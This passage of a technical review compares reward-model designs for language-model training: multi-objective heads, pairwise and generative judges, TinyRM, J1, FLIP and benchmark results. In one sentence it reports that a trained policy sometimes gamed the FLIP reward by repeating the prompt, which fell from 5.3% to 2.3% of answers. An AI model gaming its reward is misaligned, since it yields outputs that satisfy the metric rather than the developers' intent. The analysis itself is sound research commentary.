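The added data could explain much of it. The gate's training pairs include 80,000 on step-by-step mathematics and 50,000 on code, and RewardBench's reasoning section consists of mathematics and code. Some of the other pairs come from collections that Dong and colleagues had prepared, so FsfairX may already have been trained on part of the data.

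ArmoRM's training data may also have helped it on hard chat, because GPT-4 supplied both the labels for three of that section's six parts and the UltraFeedback ratings that ArmoRM learned from. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of match can matter a great deal. They compared their own reward model, trained on human labels, with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4 judgements. Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, while the two were within about 2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people.

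The verbosity correction is harder to assess. If it works, it should help on RM-Bench, where an elaborate style can hide an error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 69.2 for ArmoRM on that benchmark and 64.7 for Skywork's single-score 8-billion-parameter model, although Skywork's model is ahead on RewardBench. These results are consistent with a benefit from the correction, but Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose developers addressed such biases through the training data, scores 71.3 on RM-Bench, so a model can do as well without it.

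The closest thing to a control for ArmoRM is URM, which adds a different head to the same starting model, FsfairX. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) describes this head, which gives each quality a probability distribution instead of a single number. URM raised the average over RewardBench's four main sections from 84.4 to 89.9, compared with 90.4 for ArmoRM in the same table. URM lost 2.5 points on chat and gained 13.6 on hard chat and 9.3 on reasoning, a pattern similar to ArmoRM's. A gain of this size therefore does not require ArmoRM's combination of 19 objectives and a gate.

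URM scored 92.9, only slightly higher than the 92.5 of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model it was built on. If separate objectives were a large advantage in themselves, they should have helped more, although Skywork's high starting score left less room for improvement. FsfairX probably had weaknesses that several kinds of further training could repair.

Two training runs that need little computation would answer much of the question. The first would train one ordinary scalar head on ArmoRM's saved features, using the gate's million pairs, to show how much the data contributed. The second would repeat this with 19 objectives and fixed weights to isolate the gate's effect.

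### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

ArmoRM is based on the idea that detailed ratings contain information that preference pairs lose. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a version of this idea in a much better controlled experiment. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed, which left 6,766 pairs for training. Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

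They tried three forms of the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $\Delta = r_c - r_r$ for the lead of the chosen answer and $m$ for the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The regular loss ignores $m$. The margin loss requires a larger lead when the preference is stronger, and the scaled loss multiplies the penalty:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(\Delta - m)}\right), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = m \ln\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

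When the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher on a pair marked "much better", the regular loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The scaled loss gives more weight to clear preferences without requiring a particular gap between the scores.

| Training method | RewardBench, four sections |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
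| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained on preferences alone differ by 0.3 points, too little to favour either. The strength of a preference seems to be useful information, since the scaled loss beats the regular one by 1.2 points, but a model needs only a single output to use it.

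The four extra qualities did not help. To combine the five scores into one, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each quality, about 4 million combinations if they tried them all, and chose the combination with the best RewardBench score. Tuning on the test should have raised the five-quality model's score, yet it finished 0.6 points behind the model trained on helpfulness alone. However, the weights were the same for every prompt, so a gating network might have made better use of the extra scores.

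Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result in the table. The gain seems to depend on having both kinds of annotation. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. One reason may be that ratings are coarse. Annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

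Reversing the order, with Bradley-Terry training first and rating prediction second, gave only 92.2. A Bradley-Terry model's scores can range from about −35 to 5, and the researchers suggest that retraining it to predict ratings from 0 to 4 therefore starts with very large errors. ArmoRM also fits ratings after Bradley-Terry training, but it avoids this problem by adding new heads and leaving the backbone unchanged.

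All these differences are small. The table reports one score per setting, and the researchers used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model. Removing training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench lowered the best of these models from 93.7 to 93.3, a change about as large as some of the gaps between methods.

### Other heads on Skywork's backbones

QRM extends ArmoRM's design to distributions. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes several linear layers for each quality, each of which predicts a different quantile of the rating. The standard loss for quantile $\tau$, with $t$ the true rating and $q$ the prediction, is

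$$L_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(t - q) & \text{if } t \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - t) & \text{if } t < q \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting 0.1 too low gives a loss of 0.09, and predicting 0.1 too high gives a loss of 0.01. The layer's prediction therefore settles near the value that 90% of ratings fall below. A gate that takes the prompt as input mixes the distributions for the separate qualities into one. This combined distribution can distinguish between two answers with the same average score, such as one with a narrow distribution and one that is likely to be either very good or very bad. A developer who wants to avoid bad answers could prefer the first.

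On public leaderboards, multi-objective reward models tend to rank close to similar plain ones. In the September 2025 RewardBench ranking listed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter QRM was third and Skywork's plain model with the same Gemma 2 backbone was fourth. Among 8-billion-parameter models on Llama 3.1, Skywork's plain model was 11th, ahead of QRM at 12th and URM at 13th. ArmoRM had fallen to 24th.

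Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested reward models beyond RewardBench, comparing Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model with variants that other developers had made by changing its loss or architecture. No variant beat the original on average, though one, LDL, came very close.

| Benchmark | Original | LDL |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| PPE, user preferences | 63.6 | 62.4 |
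| PPE, correctness | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| RMB | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 64.2 |
| Average | 71.2 | 71.0 |

LDL wins on three benchmarks and loses on four, and the averages differ by 0.2 points, which is closer to a tie than a defeat. QRM, a modified model, scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2, against 75.3 for the original. Liu, Zeng and colleagues were also judging other people's changes to their own company's model, and they acknowledge that the finding applies only to this series. Even so, a developer choosing a head for general use has little reason to expect an improvement from these designs.

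MRMBench gives a similarly mixed result, but many of its scores are hard to interpret. Both versions of URM and an unrelated 2-billion-parameter model score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, as would happen if all three always chose the more common label. The harmlessness task is safer to use because its two labels are about equally common.

| Modified model | Harmlessness | Plain model | Harmlessness |
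|---|---|---|---|
| URM, Llama 3 8B | 85.0 | FsfairX | 83.2 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | Skywork 8B v0.2 | 89.0 |
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | 81.7 | Skywork 27B v0.2 | 87.2 |
| LDL, Gemma 2 27B | 85.9 | Skywork 27B v0.2 | 87.2 |

Only the URM built on FsfairX beats its plain counterpart, which is consistent with its larger gain on RewardBench. QRM's lead of 1.4 points on RewardBench 2 may not come from its head. If QRM had kept this Skywork model's backbone frozen, the two models' features should have scored about the same, as ArmoRM's and FsfairX's do. QRM's and Skywork's scores differ by 5.5 points, which suggests that the backbones differ too, perhaps because QRM started from another version.

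ArmoRM's developers named its 19 qualities in advance and needed ratings for each. SARM, introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), instead gets separate scores from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the backbone's features as a list in which only a few entries are active for any one answer. Researchers can then work out what an entry represents by looking at the answers that activate it. The paper reports that this doesn't reduce quality on RewardBench 2 and that versions built on a 3-billion-parameter backbone are competitive with larger models. However, the other models' scores come from the public leaderboard, and those models had different backbones and training data. The comparison can therefore show that SARM is usable, but it can't isolate the head's effect on accuracy.

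### Are separate scores easier to understand and adjust?

Multi-objective heads are useful for interpretability as well as accuracy. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a score based 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length. A developer who can see this breakdown, which an ordinary scalar head doesn't provide, can spot the length bias and remove the weight on length.

Reward models trained on ratings also produce scores with a fixed meaning, which may matter more than half a point of accuracy for data filtering. On the scale that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means unhelpful, so a developer filtering training data can keep every answer that scores above 3. Their best Bradley-Terry model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be rejected as chosen.

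ArmoRM's 19 contributions add up exactly to the final score, but this breakdown can still mislead. Several objectives overlap heavily, such as the two for helpfulness, and the gate can shift weight between them with little effect on the score. A low weight therefore doesn't prove that a quality was unimportant. Each objective is also only as accurate as its linear fit. Huo and colleagues trained a classifier on ArmoRM's features to sort answers into three levels of correctness, and it was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. ArmoRM's correctness objective is a linear fit to the same kind of rating on the same features, so it is probably noisy too.

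Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report an experiment that uses the objectives to find a bias or changes the weights to fix one, so adjustable scores are a plausible benefit that still needs testing.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the internals of ArmoRM and Skywork's single-score 8-billion-parameter model on about 695 RewardBench pairs, tracing how the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers built up over each model's 32 layers. In Skywork's model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whatever the quality tested. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through, and varied much more from pair to pair. The components that contributed most were nearly the same for every quality in Skywork's model but differed more across qualities in ArmoRM.

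Nadaf interprets these differences as signs of ArmoRM's multi-objective design. This is doubtful, because ArmoRM uses the layers of FsfairX, which Dong and colleagues trained to produce a single score. Those layers stayed frozen when the 19 objectives were added, so the objectives cannot have changed how the layers work. The differences could instead come from how the analysis reads the layers, or from how FsfairX and Skywork's model were each trained. Running the same analysis on FsfairX with its original head would help distinguish these explanations. By default, Nadaf's software also represents ArmoRM by the plain average of its 19 objectives, which leaves out the gate.

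His main finding is that, in both models, the components that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. He swapped the output of one component at a time between the preferred and the rejected answer and measured how far the score moved. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork's model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. He ran this test on only one pair per quality, so the exact figures mean little, but the result is a reason not to treat a breakdown of a score as an explanation of what caused it.

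Nadaf also tested both models for biases. ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident wording and heavier formatting, while Skywork's model gave lower scores to both. ArmoRM showed almost no preference on length, and Skywork's model favoured shorter answers. ArmoRM's length result is what its verbosity correction should produce, but the length test used only three pairs of answers, and the other two tests used two pairs each.

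Developers can get separate scores without using them to determine the final one. ArmoRM's 19 heads are linear probes on a model trained to give a single score, and the same kind of probe can be attached to almost any open reward model as a diagnostic. Huo and colleagues did something similar during reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model's head. For each of six qualities, they grouped a single-score model's features into clusters. When a new answer's features lay far from every cluster, they treated its reward as unreliable and left the answer out of training. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they trained each method only once.

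## Small models that compare two answers or write a judgement first

Besides using a scalar head, developers can make the task easier for a small backbone by letting it read both answers together, so that it only has to find the difference between them, or by letting it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In an experiment that tried both on the same labelled data, reading the answers together raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Written reasoning, helped by a lot of extra training data, added another 4 to 7 points.

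### From one answer to two

In that experiment, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained three designs on each of two backbones, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first has an ordinary scalar head. The second reads the prompt and both answers and predicts one token, A or B, without writing anything else. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct letter:

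$$L = -\ln P(\text{correct letter} \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

The third, GRAM-R², writes a comparison of the answers before the letter.

| Backbone | Design | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Scalar head | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| | Both answers, one letter | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| | GRAM-R² | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| 8B | Scalar head | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| | Both answers, one letter | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| | GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 81.0 |

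The 3B model that reads both answers beats the 8B model with a scalar head on both benchmarks, though only by 1.1 and 2.2 points. The scalar models differ from each other by at most 1.0 point, so on these tests the design mattered more than the size.

A model that compares two answers may pick a different one when their order is swapped, or rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Scalar scores always put answers in a consistent order. A model that only compares pairs also can't give a single answer its own score, and most reinforcement learning algorithms need that score.

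### TinyRM

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, applied the same idea to much smaller backbones. TinyRM uses ModernBERT, an encoder available with 150 million or 400 million parameters. Encoders learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, and Pan framed preference prediction as the same task. The input contains an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", the prompt, both answers labelled 0 and 1, and a sentence that names the better answer but leaves its label blank. The model fills the blank with 0 or 1. Pan reports that an ordinary classification head and a version that labelled every token both did worse, but gives no figures.

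She merged RewardBench's two chat sections and trained a separate specialist for each of the three resulting domains. All the specialists had some frozen layers, but only the reasoning specialists used the LoRA variant DoRA, with a rank of 128. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, an adapter of that rank has a quarter as many trainable parameters as the matrix, a much smaller reduction than in Google's LoRA experiments.

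| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one general model | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

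Pan's abstract describes TinyRM as rivalling models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety. The 400M reasoning specialist matches the 70B model on reasoning, with a lead too small to mean much. It trails by 3.5 points on safety and 10.9 on chat. The average also favours TinyRM, which is weakest on chat, because it gives chat a third of the weight, whereas RewardBench's two chat sections would give it half.

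The ratio of 175 compares the 70B model with one specialist. Covering all three domains would take 1.2 billion parameters, which is still very few, and a way to send each prompt to the right specialist. RewardBench labels each prompt with its domain, but real users don't. When Pan trained a single 400M model on all the data, it averaged 75.6, lower than the three 150M specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights into one model did not work well across all domains either. The evidence therefore suggests that a narrow specialist can match a 70B generalist in one domain, which is less surprising than a tiny general reward model would be.

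The two models were also tested differently. RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer separately, but TinyRM was given both answers together. Pan acknowledges this and argues that developers could do the same in real deployments. In the GRAM-R² experiment, giving the model both answers added up to 3.2 points, so this difference alone could account for TinyRM's 0.6-point lead on reasoning. Pan also searched over learning rates, DoRA ranks, instructions and the number of frozen layers, and mentions no separate validation set, so the best settings may slightly overfit the benchmark.

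It is also unclear which part of the recipe helped, because Pan left ablations to future work. She reports that DoRA gave large gains over full tuning on reasoning but gives no figures. The number of frozen layers varies without a pattern, from 26 in the large chat specialist to 2 in the small one.

TinyRM's weakness on chat may come more from its training than its size. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, an older encoder of similar size, does better than TinyRM on chat but worse than guessing on reasoning. Pan's chat specialist scored 83.9 instead of 78.8 when she fine-tuned it on conversations first. All her results are on the original RewardBench, which is easier than RewardBench 2.

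### Learning to write a judgement

Preference pairs rarely come with reasons, so a developer who wants a reward model to write a judgement first has to get the reasons elsewhere. For GRAM-R², Wang, Mu and colleagues got them from a second model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained on about 40,500 examples to explain why a given preference was correct. They used it to add explanations to a million labelled pairs, then trained the reward model on those pairs. In each of three further rounds, the reward model labelled 500,000 new pairs, the 14B model explained the labels, and the researchers trained the reward model again on all the data.

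Wang, Mu and colleagues report gains on RM-Bench of 10.1 points over the 8B scalar model and 6.9 over the model that outputs one letter. Those figures match a version that votes over 16 judgements, while with one judgement the gains are 9.7 and 6.5. Some of that improvement must come from the 1.5 million extra pairs and the larger model's explanations, which the simpler designs did not have, so the table cannot show how much writing a judgement helps by itself.

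*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used far less data. Its models read a rubric (a written description of what counts as a good answer), the prompt and one or two answers, then write their reasoning and a score. The researchers chose 20,000 varied examples from over a million public ones and had DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, judge them. They kept the roughly 14,000 judgements that agreed with the known labels and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce them.

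| Backbone | RewardBench, untrained | RewardBench, R3 | RM-Bench, untrained | RM-Bench, R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.8 | 87.5 | 74.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.7 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.7 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 84.0 |

The smaller models gained most from training, which narrowed the gap between the 4B and 14B models from 6.9 points to 2.1 on RewardBench and from 7.5 to 3.4 on RM-Bench.

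Removing the written reasoning from the 14B model's training data lowered its score from 90.2 to 82.6 on RewardBench and from 83.5 to 71.2 on RM-Bench. Both lower scores are well below those of the untrained model. Qwen3 probably reasons before it answers by default, and training on verdicts alone would have taught it to stop. The ablation shows that removing reasoning harms a model that already relies on it, but it gives little evidence about how R3 would compare with a scalar head trained on the same examples.

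R3's results also allow a comparison between LoRA and full tuning. The ablation's complete model used LoRA, and the 14B model in the table used full tuning on the same 14,000 examples. LoRA scored 90.2 on RewardBench and 83.5 on RM-Bench, while full tuning scored 89.6 and 84.0. The choice seems to make little difference for a generative reward model of this size.

The claim that the 4B R3 model beats its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is less secure. Anugraha and colleagues report RM-Bench scores of 80.6 for the 4B model and 78.8 for DeepSeek-R1, but *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.6 for DeepSeek-R1. In the R3 results, DeepSeek-R1 scores only 66.2 on the mathematics questions, far below the 84.0 of an untrained 4B model, so something in the test set-up probably lowered its score.

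### J1 at 8B and 70B

J1 is the best test here of what size adds to a model that writes judgements, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B and a 70B version by the same method on the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model wrote the rejected answer in response to an altered version of the prompt. The other 5,000 pairs each contain a correct and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Because the better answer in each pair is known, the researchers could train the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The training did not specify what to write before the verdict, but the judge learned to list criteria, draft its own reference answer and check the two answers against it.

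| Benchmark | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| PPE, user preferences | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |

The trained 8B model matches or beats the untrained 70B model on RewardBench and RM-Bench. But the same training also improves the 70B model, which stays 6 to 18 points ahead of the trained 8B model on the five benchmarks. On PPE's correctness questions, training widened the gap from 11.0 to 13.7 points. Telling a correct solution from a wrong one often requires something close to solving the problem, which an 8B model may be unable to do however long it writes. The backbones differ in version as well as size, since the 70B is Llama 3.3 and the 8B is the older Llama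 3.1.

The 18-point gap on JudgeBench partly reflects the benchmark's rule on contradictory verdicts. J1 8B changed its verdict in 27.7% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped. Its accuracy was 63.1% in one order and 51.4% in the other. Averaged over the two orders, the gap to the 70B model is 13.5 points.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained versions that score one answer at a time, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. On JudgeBench, the 8B version scores 57.7 and the 70B version 60.0, a difference of 8 pairs out of 350. These figures count ties as mistakes, and the 70B version gave equal scores in 16.6% of cases, against 8.0% for the 8B version. With half credit for ties, the scores would be 61.7 for the 8B version and 68.3 for the 70B version. PPE's correctness questions are a better guide because they include about 12,700 pairs. The 8B version scores 53.8 on them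 and the 70B version 65.0, so the larger model keeps its advantage when answers are scored separately.

A written judgement is not always better than a scalar head. ArmoRM scores 60.9 overall on PPE in a single pass, while J1 8B scores 59.8 after writing about 500 tokens. However, ArmoRM was trained on around a million pairs, roughly 45 times as many as J1.

### FLIP: inferring the prompt from the answer

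Small models are often better at producing text than at judging it. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, designed FLIP around that difference. FLIP needs no training. A general language model reads only the answer and writes the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The reward is the overlap between the words of this inferred instruction $x'$ and those of the real prompt $x$, known as the F1 score:

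$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in } x + \text{words in } x'}$$

Suppose the prompt is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the model infers "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Without "the" and "an", the two have 6 and 9 words, with 4 in common, so the reward is 8/15, or 0.53. An answer that kept to three causes would probably lead to a closer guess and a higher reward, while an answer about another subject would get a reward close to zero.

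Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested 13 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on four domains of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. They compared FLIP with three ways of prompting the same models for a verdict: rating each answer, ranking all four, and comparing pairs. The table compares FLIP with the best of these three methods for each size of Qwen3 model.

| Qwen3 backbone | Best direct judgement | FLIP | FLIP, focus domain | FLIP, mean of other three |
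|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.2 | 36.3 | 65.7 | 26.4 |
| 1.7B | 25.9 | 35.5 | 58.6 | 27.8 |
| 4B | 29.9 | 38.1 | 66.8 | 28.6 |
| 8B | 32.2 | 39.7 | 72.2 | 28.8 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 29.2 |
| 32B | 34.4 | 39.6 | 76.3 | 27.4 |

FLIP's score rises by only about 3 points as model size grows from 0.6B to 32B parameters. Direct judgement improves much faster with size and can overtake FLIP. With Gemma 3 27B, for example, comparing pairs scores 45.1 and FLIP scores 37.3.

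Nearly all of FLIP's advantage comes from the focus domain, which tests whether an answer stays on the question. On factuality, precise instruction following and mathematics, the 13 small models average 26%, hardly better than guessing. FLIP does poorly there because, for example, a wrong solution to an equation usually suggests the same equation as a right one. The researchers also left out safety, where the correct response to a harmful request is often a refusal, and ties, where the answers are single words.

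FLIP's headline gain of 79.6% is a relative improvement over methods that scored below chance. Across the 13 models, FLIP averages 34.5 and the three alternatives average between 17.3 and 21.0. The alternatives score this low because an unreadable verdict or a tie counts as wrong. Wang, Brahman and colleagues reasonably argue that a real system couldn't use such output either. When they counted only usable outputs, FLIP still led by 6 to 14 points, scoring 40.2 against 26.6 to 34.3 for the alternatives.

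A scalar head trained on preference data does far better than FLIP. On the same four domains, Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen3, scores 79.5 on focus, 58.0 on factuality, 40.0 on instruction following and 71.6 on mathematics. It averages 62.3, well above FLIP with any backbone in the table. FLIP is mainly useful to developers who have no preference data and can't afford to collect any.

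Even a weak reward signal can help in training. Wang, Brahman and colleagues used such signals to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its average score over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 63.5 when Qwen3 1.7B rated its answers directly, and to 64.6 when the same model used FLIP. With Qwen3 4B, the scores were 64.1 and 64.9. An obvious way to hack the FLIP reward is to repeat the prompt in the answer, but the policy did this less often after training. Full repetition fell from 5.3% of answers to 2.3%.

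### When a small generative model stops being cheap

The compute needed for a judgement depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. The table is for a prompt of 100 tokens with two answers of 400 tokens each. It uses the rule of two operations per parameter per token and J1's typical lengths, about 500 tokens for a comparison and 350 for a judgement of one answer.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations to judge the pair |
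|---|---|---|---|
| 400M encoder, both answers | 900 | 0 | 0.7 trillion |
| 8B, scalar head | 1,000 | 0 | 16 trillion |
| 8B, written comparison | 900 | 500 | 22 trillion |
| 8B, a judgement of each answer | 1,000 | 700 | 27 trillion |
| 70B, scalar head | 1,000 | 0 | 140 trillion |
| 70B, written comparison | 900 | 500 | 196 trillion |

If we count only arithmetic, writing a judgement does not take very much computation. An 8B model that writes 500 tokens does 1.4 times the work of an 8B scalar model and less than a sixth of the work of a 70B one. It could write about 7,850 tokens before it did as much work as the 70B scalar model. The margin is much smaller between models of similar size. A 4B model does as much work as an 8B scalar model after writing 1,100 tokens. R3's training examples run to as many as 4,096 tokens, and a 4B model that wrote that much would do two and a half times the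 work of the 8B scalar model.

Writing a judgement is slow because the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token. For an 8B model at two bytes per parameter, that is 16 gigabytes per token, or 8,000 gigabytes for a 500-token judgement. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one comparison takes at least 2.4 seconds. Two H100s running the 70B scalar model could score both answers in well under half a second. A server that handles many comparisons at once can share each reading of the weights among them, which brings the GPU time per comparison closer to what the figures in the table imply. A small generative model is therefore better suited to filtering a large dataset overnight than to choosing an answer while a user waits.

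The number of comparisons also grows with the number of answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers with the 70B scalar model takes about 1,120 trillion operations. The 8B model needs 336 trillion for a knockout of 15 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Comparing all 120 pairs with the 8B model takes about 2,690 trillion operations, 2.4 times as many as the 70B scalar model needs. The 400M encoder could compare all 120 pairs in 86 trillion.

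Voting can cancel the compute saved by using a small model. Voting over 32 written comparisons per pair raises J1 8B's score on PPE's correctness questions from 59.2 to 61.9. This takes about 270 trillion operations for the example pair, even if the model processes the answers only once. J1 70B scores 72.9 with a single comparison, which takes 196 trillion operations.

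## Small against large on public benchmarks

Most claims that small reward models match large ones rest on benchmark tables that compare models from different developers. In 2024, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of a 340-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. In 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model by an average of 12 points across seven benchmarks. The first result depends heavily on how RewardBench weights its sections. The second is much more reliable, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size because the two models were trained on different data.

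### ArmoRM against Nemotron-4 340B

Wang, Xiong and colleagues call ArmoRM's performance "nearly on par" with that of the larger Nemotron-4 340B reward model, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated answers.

| RewardBench section | ArmoRM 8B | Nemotron-4 340B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 95.8 | +1.1 |
| Hard chat | 76.8 | 87.1 | −10.3 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 91.5 | +0.7 |
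| Reasoning | 97.3 | 93.7 | +3.6 |
| Mean of these four | 90.8 | 92.0 | −1.2 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 67.4 | +6.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 89.3 | −0.3 |

The gap grows from 0.3 points to 1.2 without the older test sets, which later papers often leave out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, lists averages over only the other four sections, 90.8 for ArmoRM and 92.2 for Nemotron.

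The averages also obscure a large difference on hard chat, where many wrong answers look convincing. ArmoRM scores 10.3 points below Nemotron there but makes up most of the gap with small leads elsewhere. A developer who needed a reward model to catch such answers would have had good reason to prefer Nemotron.

However, not all 8-billion-parameter models had this weakness. The same 2026 paper lists Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 at 88.4 on hard chat and 93.1 over the four sections, ahead of Nemotron on both. Some of that lead may come from GPT-4 judgements in Skywork's training data, since GPT-4 also labelled part of hard chat.

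RM-Bench better supports the claim that ArmoRM matched Nemotron. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report scores of 69.2 for ArmoRM and 69.5 for Nemotron, and the two differ by at most 0.6 points on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. Both scores are far below the maximum, so a better model could have scored much higher. Nemotron's extra 332 billion parameters gave it no visible advantage on this test, at least with the training it received.

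### Skywork-Reward-V2 against earlier 70B models

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and ordinary scalar heads. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained them with the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs. For one of the eight, an experimental 8B model, they also used pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. They compared the series with earlier models on seven benchmarks, counting the two parts of PPE separately. The strongest earlier open model in the comparison was INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from 2024.

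| Benchmark | Skywork V2 1.7B | Skywork V2 8B | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.3 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.3 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| PPE, user preferences | 67.6 | 77.3 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 70.5 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| RMB | 78.1 | 86.4 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | 78.7 | 92.8 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench | 72.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 85.8 | 73.8 |

The 8B model, built on Llama 3.1, scores higher on all seven benchmarks. It leads by only 1.3 points on RewardBench but by 7 to 19 points on the others, which is too much to be explained by sampling error or a convenient choice of benchmark. Overlap between training and test data is a separate concern, covered in a later section.

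Much of the 8B model's 17.4-point lead over INF-ORM on RM-Bench comes from the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The 8B model is right on 86.5% of these and INF-ORM on 54.0%, hardly better than guessing. On the easy comparisons, the lead is only 4.9 points. Other large models also did poorly on the hard comparisons, with NVIDIA's 70B reward model scoring 47.8% and its 340B model 56.1%. A large backbone therefore does not prevent a reward model from learning to favour elaborate answers, and an 8B model can largely avoid doing so.

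The comparison is closer for the 1.7B model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe its results as "effectively bridging the model size gap", and it beats INF-ORM on five of the seven benchmarks. Its average lead is 1.4 points, or 0.9 if PPE counts once instead of twice. The 3.4-point lead on user preferences is reliable because that test has about 16,000 pairs. The 2.7-point lead on JudgeBench is unreliable because Liu, Zeng and colleagues give its four subjects equal weight and coding has only 42 pairs, so five more correct coding pairs would raise the score by 3 points.

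INF-ORM beats the 1.7B model by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on RewardBench 2. About three-quarters of the RewardBench 2 gap comes from the ties domain, where the 1.7B model scores 48.7 and INF-ORM 86.2. On the other five domains, the average gap is 2.3 points. The 1.7B model is slightly better at instruction following and mathematics, and worse at factuality, safety and focus. Its low score on ties could matter in reinforcement learning, because a reward model that gives very different scores to equally correct answers pushes the policy towards some of them for no good reason.

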